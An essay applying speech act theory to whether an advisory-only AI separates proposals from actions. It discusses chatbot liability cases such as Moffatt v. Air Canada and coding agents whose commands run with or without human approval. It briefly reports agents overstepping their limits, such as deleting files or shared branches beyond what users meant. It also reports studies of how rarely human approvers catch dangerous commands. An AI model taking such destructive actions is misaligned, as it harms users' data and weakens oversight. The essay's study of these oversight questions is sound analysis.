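# Is There a Clean Line Between AI Proposals and AI Actions?

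## Speech as action, and what an advisory-only AI is

Some plans for keeping artificial intelligence safe limit a system to answering questions, making forecasts or recommending a course of action, and leave people to decide what happens next. These plans need a distinction between proposing something and doing it. It is not obvious where that distinction falls, because people mostly ask for answers in order to act on them, and an answer that could never influence anyone would be useless. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem since the mid-twentieth century in speech act theory, which examines what people do in saying things.

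A friend says "Sell the shares today" over lunch to someone who owns shares. A broker with authority to trade for the owner phones a dealing desk and says the same thing. A computer program sends the same words to a stock exchange, where software treats them as an order and finds a buyer. In which of these cases has someone or something acted?

Only the program's message leads to a sale without a further decision by anyone on the owner's side, though its words are the same as the friend's. The broker has not quite sold the shares, because a clerk at the desk still has to place the trade and might refuse. The friend only talked, but advising the sale is also an action, and the owner can complain about it next week.

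### Three acts in one utterance

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin supplied a vocabulary for such cases in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), his distinction between three acts has something like canonical status in later work.

In Austin's own example, one man says to another, "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, which is to urge, advise or order the other man to shoot. The perlocutionary effects are what the words bring about in the hearer, who may be persuaded, alarmed or led to fire. In the case of the shares, the locutionary act is the same for the friend and the broker, but the illocutionary act is advice from one and an order from the other. The perlocutionary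 effect is whatever follows in the hearer, which may be a sale, worry or nothing.

A rough test for telling the last two apart is whether a speaker can perform the act by saying "I hereby" followed by the verb. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but nobody can persuade by saying "I hereby persuade you". Persuasion requires a change in the hearer's mind, which the speaker cannot bring about just by announcing it. Austin thought such verbal tests useful but slippery.

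Austin put more weight on a difference between speech and other physical action. When a man shoots a donkey, his finger moves, then the trigger, then the bullet, and it is hard to say where his act ends and its consequences begin. Speech has a natural break between the act and its consequences. The consequences of saying something are not normally further sayings, and ordinary language has many verbs, such as "warn" and "order", that name the act without its consequences. If the hearer then does what the speaker wanted, Austin counted that as a second act, so "I ordered him and he obeyed" reports two acts by two people.

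Austin did not conclude that speech is harmless. He remarked in a footnote that plain information almost always affects what people do, and that one person may deter another from a plan just by innocently mentioning what would come of it. The break between a speech act and its consequences marks where the speaker's act ends, but the speaker's influence continues past it.

### What an utterance needs in order to count

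Austin's lectures began with a narrower class of utterances, which he called performatives. A performative performs the act it names. A person who says "I resign" is not describing a resignation, and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is not a report about betting. (The machine-learning term "performative prediction", for a forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts, is a separate idea.)

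Besides the right words, a performative usually needs an accepted convention, suitable circumstances and a speaker with the right standing. Philosophers call these requirements felicity conditions. Austin sorted the failures into two groups. In a misfire, the act is not performed at all, as when someone offers a bet after the race is over or a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct. In an abuse, the act is performed but is hollow. A man who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised.

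Some acts also need uptake, which means the hearer must recognize or accept the utterance as an act of a certain kind. A bet requires someone to take it. A person who shouts a warning has not warned anyone if nobody hears it or everyone takes it as a joke.

Authority matters in the same way. In another of Austin's examples, one castaway on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, and the other replies, "I don't take orders from you". A ship's captain could have given that order in the same words. Similarly, if someone without authority over the account tells the broker "Sell the shares today", the instruction misfires as an order, even if a careless clerk sells the shares anyway.

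Austin observed that a person can place a bet by putting a coin into a totalisator, the machine that takes bets at a racecourse. Conventional acts do not always require speech or a person at the other end. A program's message to an exchange can therefore count as an order to sell under the exchange's rules, whether or not a program can perform speech acts in its own right.

### How Austin's first division broke down

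At the start of the lectures, Austin distinguished performatives from "constatives", utterances such as "The cat is on the mat" that state something and are true or false. To utter a performative was to do something rather than just to say something, and he called performatives felicitous or infelicitous instead of true or false. He presented this distinction as provisional, then spent several lectures arguing against it.

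The first problem was that the list of failures also applied to statements. If someone says that all John's children are bald when John has no children, the remark fails because it refers to nothing, which is not quite the same as being false. A sale fails in much the same way when the goods no longer exist. Someone who says that the cat is on the mat without believing it is insincere in the same way as a person who makes a promise without meaning to keep it. People can also judge performatives against the facts. If someone says "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" when the bull is half asleep, the warning is still real and sincere, but people would naturally criticise it as mistaken, just as they would a statement.

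Austin then looked for a feature of grammar or vocabulary that would mark utterances that perform actions, but neither gave a reliable test. His first examples all had "I" and a verb in the present tense, as in "I bet" and "I name this ship". But an officer can give an order by saying "Turn right", and an umpire can dismiss a batsman by saying "Out". A spectator can also call a player "off-side", the same word the referee uses, without ruling the player off-side.

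Austin's best candidate was an indirect test. Perhaps every performative could be expanded into a standard form, as an umpire's "Out" becomes "I give you out". Verbs that fit this form have an asymmetry that a verb like "run" lacks, since saying "I bet" makes a bet while saying "he bets" only reports one. But the test admitted some utterances it should have excluded and excluded some it should have admitted. "I state that" passes, although stating was meant to be the opposite of a performative. Insulting someone is plainly something people do with words, yet English has no formula "I insult you" that performs the insult.

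So in the seventh lecture Austin abandoned the search and asked more generally in what senses saying anything is also doing something. The three acts are his answer. In this scheme, stating is an illocutionary act, like warning, betting and arguing. It even requires a kind of standing. A person who cannot see into the next room is not in a position to state how many people are in it, and can only guess. Truth is also a less simple standard than it first appeared. "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but useless to a geographer, and Austin thought it pointless to ask whether it is really true or false.

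Austin's student John Searle wrote in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that making a statement is as much an illocutionary act as making a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate over whether "I order you to clean the kitchen" is an assertion as well as an order. On either view, asserting is something a speaker does.

Even after Austin's distinction collapsed, Searle set apart one class of utterances, declarations, such as "You're fired" and "I appoint you chairman". A successful declaration makes what it says true. Apart from a few that concern language itself, declarations depend on an institution, such as a company or a court, and on the speaker's place in it. "You're fired" ends a job if the manager says it, but not if a passer-by does. For this class at least, the difference that Austin could not find in grammar lies in the institution and the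 speaker's role there.

### How far the parallel goes

AI outputs seem to fall into two classes, proposals and actions, much as utterances first seemed to Austin to fall into two kinds. The classes look quite distinct as long as the examples are a weather forecast and a moving robot arm. Austin came to regard his own clearest examples as extreme, marginal cases that had given rise to the idea of two separate kinds of utterance. His experience is a reason to ask whether any feature of an AI's output separates proposals from actions, and to distrust a line that only easy cases support. It is also a reason to look elsewhere when that search fails, because the difference may lie in who has authority or in whether anybody is free to refuse.

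But a defender of the line can accept everything Austin argued and still keep the line. Austin showed that stating is an act, but not that it is as dangerous as shooting, and a safety plan has to address consequences, whatever we call an act. The defender cares about what the hearer does next, which Austin himself distinguished from the speaker's act. Austin also had to find his line in language as it already existed, whereas an engineer can create one by leaving out the system's connection to the exchange.

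Austin's natural break between speech and its consequences depends on a hearer who understands the words and then does something of a different kind. There may be no such hearer between two programs. One signal sets off another of the same kind, much as one physical movement causes another when a finger pulls a trigger. If that is right, Austin's argument supports a line between proposals and actions where people read the output, but gives little support where software does.

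### What advice leaves to the hearer

Austin listed advising in the same class as ordering, among acts that exercise powers, rights or influence. Searle also grouped the two together, as "directives", which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. He used an example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe to explain what directives have in common. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the till the two lists are identical. If the man has bought pork chops and both lists have "bacon", the detective can put the mistake right by correcting his list, but the shopper cannot. Advice and orders are like the shopper's list, because the world is meant to match them.

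On Searle's account, advice is an attempt to bring something about, though it may be a very modest one. This makes it a little harder to treat a proposal as the opposite of such an attempt.

Whether an utterance is advice or an order depends partly on the speaker's status relative to the hearer. Searle noted that if a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is in all likelihood an order, but if the private says the same words to the general, they are a suggestion, a proposal or a request. When status is unclear, the hearer may not be able to tell from the words alone. Austin pointed out that someone who just says "Go" could be ordering or merely advising, and the hearer may be entitled to take it either way.

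Advice and orders also differ in what the speaker expects of the hearer. *How to Guide with Words* (Kim, 2025), a study of moral advice, describes advising as a "hearer-first" directive. The adviser aims at the hearer's good and respects the hearer's autonomy, inviting deliberation rather than demanding compliance. An Indiana University summary of Searle's earlier work likewise describes advice as telling people which action would be best for them without committing them to it. Someone who ignores advice, perhaps after thinking it over, has only declined it, whereas ignoring an order is disobedience.

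Some see advice as a kind of testimony, a claim about what would be good for the hearer, rather than as a directive. On this view, "Sell the shares today" means roughly "Selling today would be best for you", which can be true or false. Searle himself allowed that "advise" has the grammar of a directive in only one of its senses. The dispute matters for AI because a rule that let a system state facts but not make recommendations would exclude little if the system could still state facts about the best action.

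Kim also disagrees with Austin about uptake, the audience's grasp of what the speaker is doing. Austin held that an illocutionary act does not succeed without uptake, while Kim argues that advising can be felicitous without it. If Kim is right, an adviser may have done everything that advising requires before the hearer responds, whereas a bet is incomplete until somebody takes it.

None of this makes advice safe to follow. Austin found nothing infelicitous in a man sincerely recommending something that is not in the hearer's interest. The advice is bad, but it is still advice. A man who recommends a course he privately thinks is poor is guilty of an abuse, but he has also given advice. The hearer is free to refuse, but knowing when to refuse depends on what the hearer can find out and how well they can judge it.

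### Oracles, tools and three possible lines

In AI safety, a proposal is an output that goes to someone who may accept or reject it before anything further happens. The approver is the person, institution or program that makes this decision. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" for a system that computes and displays the best action without taking it. His example, as the online forum LessWrong relates, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with several objections.)

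An advisory-only system is an AI whose outputs go only to approvers and never directly to machinery, accounts or other software. An oracle, which only answers questions, is not automatically advisory-only, because the definition depends on where the outputs go. If someone feeds an oracle's answers straight into a trading program, it is still an oracle but is no longer advisory-only.

One possible "clean line" between AI proposals and AI actions separates words from deeds, with text on one side and movements of machinery or money on the other. Austin's argument bears most directly on this version. The shares example is difficult for it because the friend and the program produce the same words, so a rule based only on words has to put both on the same side.

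Another version of the line depends on who or what carries out the output. The friend's advice goes to an owner who may ignore it, and the program's message goes to software that will execute it, so the two differ even though their wording is identical. The broker is the harder case, because the clerk at the dealing desk is a person who can refuse but whose job is to comply. Drawing the line this way requires saying how free an approver must be, and how much they must understand, for the approval to count.

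One can also draw the line by what the output was selected for. Suppose the friend had tried a hundred wordings on other shareholders and kept the one after which most of them sold. The sentence would still be advice, and the owner could still refuse it, but the friend would have picked it for its perlocutionary effect. Selection for effect means choosing or training an output because of what it will cause once someone has read it. With a human adviser one would ask about intentions, but with an AI one can also check whether anything in the process that produced the output rewarded answers for what readers went on to do.

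These lines need not coincide. A system may send every sentence to a person who is free to refuse it, even though its training favoured whatever got people to agree. Conversely, a simple program that sells whenever the price drops below a fixed figure trades without anyone's approval, but nobody chose its message for its effect on a reader.

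## An airline held liable for what its chatbot said

On 11 November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced "bereavement fares" to people who travel because a close relative has died, and Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. This was false, and the reply itself linked to a page of the same site where the airline explained that it did not accept such claims after the trip.

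Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto that day and another home five days later, then applied for the refund, which the airline did not pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

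Nobody told the tribunal that the chatbot did more than supply words. Moffatt decided to buy the tickets and could have decided not to. If the line between proposals and actions depends on whether a person was free to make the final decision, the chatbot only made a proposal, but the airline was still held liable.

### The airline's defence

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called this a remarkable submission. He replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

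Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation and found that all five parts were met. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a representation that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

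He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The ruling's arithmetic contains two slips of ten dollars, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

The decision carries little legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a list of legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Daly (2024), replying on the same list, pointed out that an employee had represented the airline because the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers. With more preparation, the airline might have found a better argument.

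### A false statement and a promise

Rivers held that Air Canada had carelessly given out false information about its own procedure, not that it had bound itself to give a refund. He aimed to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in if nobody had given him that information. A court enforcing a promise would aim to give the customer what he would have had if the promise had been kept. Here the two approaches give much the same sum, because Rivers measured the loss against the bereavement fare.

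In Austin's terms, Rivers treated the chatbot's reply as a statement and faulted it for being false. A promise can also misfire, which happens when the speaker has no standing to make it. Rivers did not need to ask whether the chatbot had authority to commit the airline to a refund, since misinforming a customer takes much less authority than binding a company.

The law of misrepresentation also covers both a speech act and its consequences, which Austin separated. Falsehood and carelessness are features of the statement, while reliance and loss are what Austin called perlocutionary effects. Moffatt believed the chatbot's reply and bought two tickets because of it. The airline was liable even though Moffatt chose to buy them, because a company that misinforms a customer can be liable for what the customer reasonably does next.

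Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe a Chinese case in which a chatbot produced the words of a promise in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). A man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and stuck to it when he objected. It then told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

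In December 2025 the court dismissed the claim. Under Chinese law an AI is not a person, so it could not commit itself to anything. It had not committed the company either, because it was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the company had used it to convey an intention to pay. In Austin's terms, the promise misfired. Liang's separate complaint about the false information also failed, because the company had posted conspicuous warnings and taken the industry's usual precautions, and Liang had not shown any harm. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court noted that the false information had not affected his later decisions.

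The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because their facts differ. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own rules to a customer, who lost money. Liang lost nothing, and the chatbot he used described a university that the chatbot's maker did not run. Neither case settles what a court should do when an airline's own chatbot explicitly promises a refund.

### Later rulings on chatbots' statements

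In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had told visitors that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued to stop such claims. According to the law firm HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. Because a consumer organisation brought the case, no patient had to show a loss, and the dispute was more about the statements than their effects. The judgment was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

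Later that month a Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that accompany search results, are Google's own content and not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). Some of the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. Google's system phrases the summaries itself, some of what they assert does not appear in any of the pages they draw on, and people harmed by a false summary would have no legal recourse if the law treated it as an ordinary search result. The last reason concerns the consequences of finding no speaker, and would apply however the system worked internally. Google was preparing to appeal in June, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. A Hamburg court had already held an operator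 liable for a false claim from Grok, the chatbot on X, according to a summary in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. California, however, passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. The firm sees signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, however careful the companies were. That goes a little further than *Moffatt*, where carelessness was part of the test. The firm has a point, though, because Rivers dealt with carelessness in a few sentences and did not discuss what precautions the airline had taken.

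### Did the chatbot state anything?

A court can attribute a statement to a company without deciding who, if anyone, performed the speech act. Philosophers have been arguing about that question for large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. (Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The events took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been something much simpler.)

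One answer is that the chatbot stated nothing. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list Gubelmann among its defenders. He argues that speaking is a kind of action, that action requires intentions, and that language models have none. His test for an intention is whether it makes sense to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberately wrong answer. An airline clerk who misstates the refund rule may have misremembered it or may be lying to make a sale, but it hardly makes sense to suppose that Air Canada's chatbot was lying. The airline's representative responded as people do to a faulty device, by noting the problem for a later update.

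This view fits the ruling quite well. If the chatbot did not act, it cannot have been responsible for its own actions, which leaves the airline as the obvious party to hold liable. The test is harder to apply to a system whose errors form a pattern. If a chatbot gave the right rule to people who had already paid and the wrong one to people still deciding, customers would start to ask whether it was doing so on purpose. Gubelmann would ask whether the goal was the chatbot's own or imposed by its makers, and he thinks current models have no goals of their own.

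Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current language models can assert, but for a different reason. They argue that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly that of being true or informative, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Training a model only to predict text doesn't give its outputs this function. Further training for correctness may do so, but people still can't sanction the model.

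Williams and Bayne explain that sanctioning, on this account, requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to that, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but losing credibility does not harm it, and it seems odd to say that it asserts anything.

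Air Canada's chatbot resembles that thermometer. Its job was to inform customers, and a complaint led the airline to plan a correction, but the chatbot lost nothing by being wrong, while the airline lost money. So the sanction test seems to favour the airline as the speaker. But Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something. A company is not conscious, and on a strict reading only its staff and owners have anything to lose.

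Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They think the case for chatbot assertion is serious, because modern chatbots have the function of informing people, appear to switch between stating facts and telling stories, and often defend, explain or withdraw what they have said. The objections are also serious, but many show only that chatbots have the required abilities in part. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is in a similar position, not quite asserting that the family went to the zoo but doing more than making a noise. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion.

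They support the comparison with evidence from inside language models. They describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two models that tracked whether a sentence was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false sentences as true, or true ones as false. This suggests that the models have something a little like belief, though other researchers have urged caution about similar earlier results.

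Green and Michel object that speech acts do not come in degrees. Somebody has either promised or not, and it is hard to see what a partial bet would be. Marsili avoids this problem by being pluralist about assertion, so a machine's utterance may satisfy one conception of assertion better than another. The problem for the airline case is more practical, because the tribunal had to decide who owed Moffatt money. Proto-assertion may describe well what a chatbot can do, but calling the chatbot a partial speaker does not help with that decision.

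### The company as speaker

The remaining answer is that the company speaks through the machine. Williams and Bayne trace this view to Nickel, who compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter says the words, but her father is making the request and is responsible for it. Green and Michel apply a similar idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines.

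This is close to what Rivers decided, and the airline case avoids one of the main objections. Williams and Bayne argue that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation it speaks for. Air Canada's chatbot had one, because it answered questions about the airline's fares on the airline's site.

But the comparison with the father is not exact. He knows what he wants his daughter to ask for, while nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone at Air Canada meant to tell customers they could claim after travelling, and the airline's own page contradicted this. If the airline was the speaker, it was telling Moffatt two incompatible things. One can say that it had endorsed in advance whatever the chatbot would produce, but that is a policy the law imposes on companies more than a description of what Air Canada intended.

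Williams and Bayne raise a second difficulty, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy may be a conduit, like someone reading out another person's script, or it may have some freedom to decide what to say on the principal's behalf. A chatbot that composes new answers seems to be more than a conduit. But a proxy with that freedom makes its own assertions about what the principal thinks, so the doubts about whether a machine can assert anything apply again.

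*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves some commitments with nobody to answer for them. The chatbot itself then seems responsible, so we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. This gap is hard to find in *Moffatt*, because the airline could withdraw the false statement, correct it and pay for the loss. Liang's case fits the argument better, because he read the words of a promise and the court found nobody bound by them.

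The view that the company is the speaker best explains the airline case, if it is treated as a rule for assigning responsibility. The rule can apply even if the chatbot has no intentions and the airline did not intend these particular words. Austin's felicity conditions already allowed institutions to decide whose words count as what. Other areas of law have their own rules for automated decisions.

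### Effects without a speaker

Even if Gubelmann is right that a language model performs no speech acts, it does not follow that confining an AI to producing text is safe, because the effects of a text depend on its readers. Williams and Bayne mention ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. The ants assert nothing, but if the sentence were "The bridge is down", a driver who read it might well turn back.

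Moffatt believed the chatbot's reply and bought the tickets, so the safety problem remains whether or not the reply counts as a perlocutionary act. Someone could object that it doesn't count, since on a fair reading of Austin such an act requires a speaker. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti similarly denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents but holds that they affect how the people who talk to them communicate.

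*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, distinguishes what a system does in producing an output from the output's real-world impacts. It covers outputs that stereotype or demean social groups or deny their existence. The paper classifies what the system does, such as describing a group stereotypically, as an illocutionary act, and the impacts as perlocutionary effects. First-order effects occur when the system generates the output, and second-order effects occur afterwards.

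In the airline case, the chatbot's behaviour was telling a customer that a late claim was possible. If Moffatt believed the reply on reading it, that belief was a first-order effect. The two purchases and the refund application, spread over the following week, were second-order effects. Someone who read the reply without knowing the airline's rules would have seen nothing wrong with it, and even someone who knew the rules could not have told from the reply alone whether anybody would act on it.

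Corvi and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can tell from a system's outputs alone whether it makes people less able to take part in public debate, a harm listed in an earlier taxonomy. They say measuring this probably requires studies of how people behave over time under different experimental conditions. If an AI only gives advice, then, a review of its answers can find false or insulting ones but cannot by itself establish what the answers lead people to do.

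The scheme treats machine outputs as illocutionary acts without first settling whether the machine is an agent, which Gubelmann would reject. It also counts the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy as a first-order effect that occurs as soon as the system reproduces a stereotype. If nobody has read the output, it is hard to see what has changed in the world, and Austin would probably have looked for a hearer. Neither problem affects the scheme's useful distinction between a system's behaviour and its consequences, which would survive replacing "illocutionary act" with "system behaviour" throughout.

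A defender of advisory-only AI could fairly say that the airline case ended rather well, because the loss was small, a person made each purchase, and the airline could refund the difference. Liability works best for harms like these, because it can compensate for them afterwards. If advisory-only AI is meant to prevent large or irreversible harm, it has to rely on the person reading an answer to catch a bad one before acting on it. Moffatt was free not to buy the tickets, and the correct rule was one click away, but Moffatt had no particular reason to check it. Rivers thought it unfair to expect customers to do that checking, but approvers in an advisory-only system would have to do it.

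## A coding agent's command, shown for approval or run at once

A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on the developer's own computer, to tidy up a project. After a few steps the language model inside the agent produces this line:

`rm -r old_site`

On a Mac or a Linux machine, the command deletes the folder "old_site" and everything in it, without moving anything to the trash. If the agent's settings require approval, the developer sees the command on the screen and can refuse it. If they don't, the folder may be gone before the developer has read anything. The command can therefore take effect without a person's decision, whereas Air Canada's chatbot could affect Moffatt's money only through what Moffatt decided to do.

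### How a line of text deletes a folder

The language model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, and another program must run any command in that text. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

*Function calling*, a similar guide from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides the process into five steps. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and its inputs. The model replies in ordinary prose or with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the tool is one that runs commands, and the input is the line above. The surrounding program reads the call and runs the command. It sends the result back to the model, which either gives a final answer or makes another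 call.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The program surrounding the model, which they call the harness, may ask the user before running a tool call, and products differ in when they ask. Of the six coding agents they compared, three asked before using their built-in tools to change a file in the user's project, and the other three made the change without asking.

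Depending on the settings, a person, a program or no one may approve a command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every command. Users could turn these requests off. In August 2026, Anthropic began making a third option the default, in which an automated check reviews commands and blocks those that look dangerous.

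The model can produce the same tool call in all these settings. You can't tell from the call whether anyone will get a chance to refuse it, so whether it is a proposal or an action depends on the receiver. Using a tool call instead of prose does matter, because a harness of this kind would not run a sentence like "You could delete the old_site folder". But the tool call only makes it possible for the harness to run the command.

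Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer's program usually receives the call together with its result, so by the time anyone can review the call, it has already been carried out.

### Convention and uptake

A tool call is like Austin's coin in the totalisator. Putting the coin in places a bet because the racecourse has agreed to treat it as one, and a tool call counts as an instruction because the harness's developers have agreed to treat text in that format as one. If a call names a tool the harness does not have, it misfires and nothing runs.

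The permission setting determines the model's authority. The harness treats each call as a request if the user leaves approval prompts on, and as an order if the user turns them off. This is the difference between Searle's general and private, except that in Claude Code the user can change the model's "rank" mid-session with a keyboard shortcut, without changing the model.

Two different things could count as uptake. The harness recognizes the format of a call, which a machine can do, and the user may then accept the call, much as someone takes a bet. If approval prompts are on, the command waits for the user to accept it. If they are off and there is no automated check, the harness recognizes the call and runs it directly, so there is no hearer at the point where Austin saw a natural break between speech and its consequences.

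If the user refuses the command, the folder is still there. One could still object that a tool call is closer to an action than advice is, even when a user sees it first. Anthropic says it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of its standard tools. Training has therefore favoured calls that work when a harness carries them out, unlike a friend's advice. The objection is fair, but it only concerns where the text comes from.

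### Rashid's four criteria

In *From Recommender to Actor*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Rashid (2026) looks for the point at which a model's output stops being merely informational and becomes an intervention in the world. The article proposes a threshold with four criteria: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid's essay about the article, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, rephrases them as questions: can the system affect anything beyond itself, does it choose its own means instead of carrying out exact orders, would its effects be hard to reverse, and do they matter, for example to somebody's rights or to public trust?

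If the answers are yes, Rashid says, the system has "delegated executable authority" and is no longer a simple assistant. (Rashid's term for what lies past the threshold is "performative action", which covers much more than Austin's performatives.)

The command to delete the folder has causal efficacy if the harness runs it at once. If the harness shows it first, the effect depends on the user. Similarly, an email that an agent has written reaches nobody while it sits in the drafts folder, but can have an effect if the agent is able to send it. A medical recommendation is harder to classify. A system that advises a doctor to stop a patient's blood-thinning drug cannot stop the drug itself, but the doctor may well do so because of the advice. If effects through a reader count, the recommendation has causal efficacy, and so did the false reply that Moffatt read. If they do not, this criterion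 comes down to whether a person decides before anything happens.

A model's autonomy depends on how much the user's request leaves it to decide. A developer who says "tidy up" leaves it far more to decide than one who says "delete old_site". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. An email can likewise follow the user's dictation closely or be the agent's own idea. The medical system has plenty of autonomy in this sense because it selects one treatment from many, even though it doesn't carry out the treatment.

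How hard a deletion is to undo depends on backups. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31% of the harms with a clear outcome were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to report disasters, so these figures probably overstate how often deletions are permanent. A draft email is easy to discard and the doctor can ignore the recommendation, but a sent email may be impossible to take back, and nobody can undo a stroke the patient has after stopping the drug.

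Moral salience varies just as much. The medical recommendation nearly always matters morally, but the folder might hold temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis, and the email might be about lunch or about firing someone.

The criteria give odd results. The medical recommendation clearly meets three of the four, or would if the doctor followed it. Immediately deleting temporary files on the user's precise instruction meets only causal efficacy. If an output must meet all four to count as an action, as Rashid's essay seems to say, the deletion is not an action, even though the files are gone. If three are enough, the advice to the doctor is an action and the deletion still is not.

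The criteria therefore work better as a scale than as a line. Three of them come in degrees, and the fourth gives a sharp answer only if we exclude effects that happen through a human reader. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung also treats agency as a matter of degree, giving each AI system a profile that covers its goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. But the profile describes a whole system, not a single output, so it can't be used to decide which of an agent's commands should wait for a person.

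Rashid could reply that a threshold on a scale is still useful, as a speed limit is. The article is mainly about governance, and it recommends records of how an action came about, chances to interrupt or correct it, and limits on what people may delegate. The criteria are sensible for those purposes. A harness that required approval for permanent deletions, but not for deleting temporary files, would follow them quite closely.

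### How often people approve

Rashid's essay places responsibility in the "human interval between knowing and doing", when a person can hesitate. Permission requests create that interval, but people seldom use it to refuse. Anthropic said in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

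People can approve nearly every request and still be paying attention. Suppose a user refuses three requests in every hundred. If those three were the only harmful ones, the user made no mistakes. If the user refuses at random, about 97% of the harmful requests get through. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so we also need to know how often people refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, not far above the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users refuse.

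The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the check still missed 11%, but agreed that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour.

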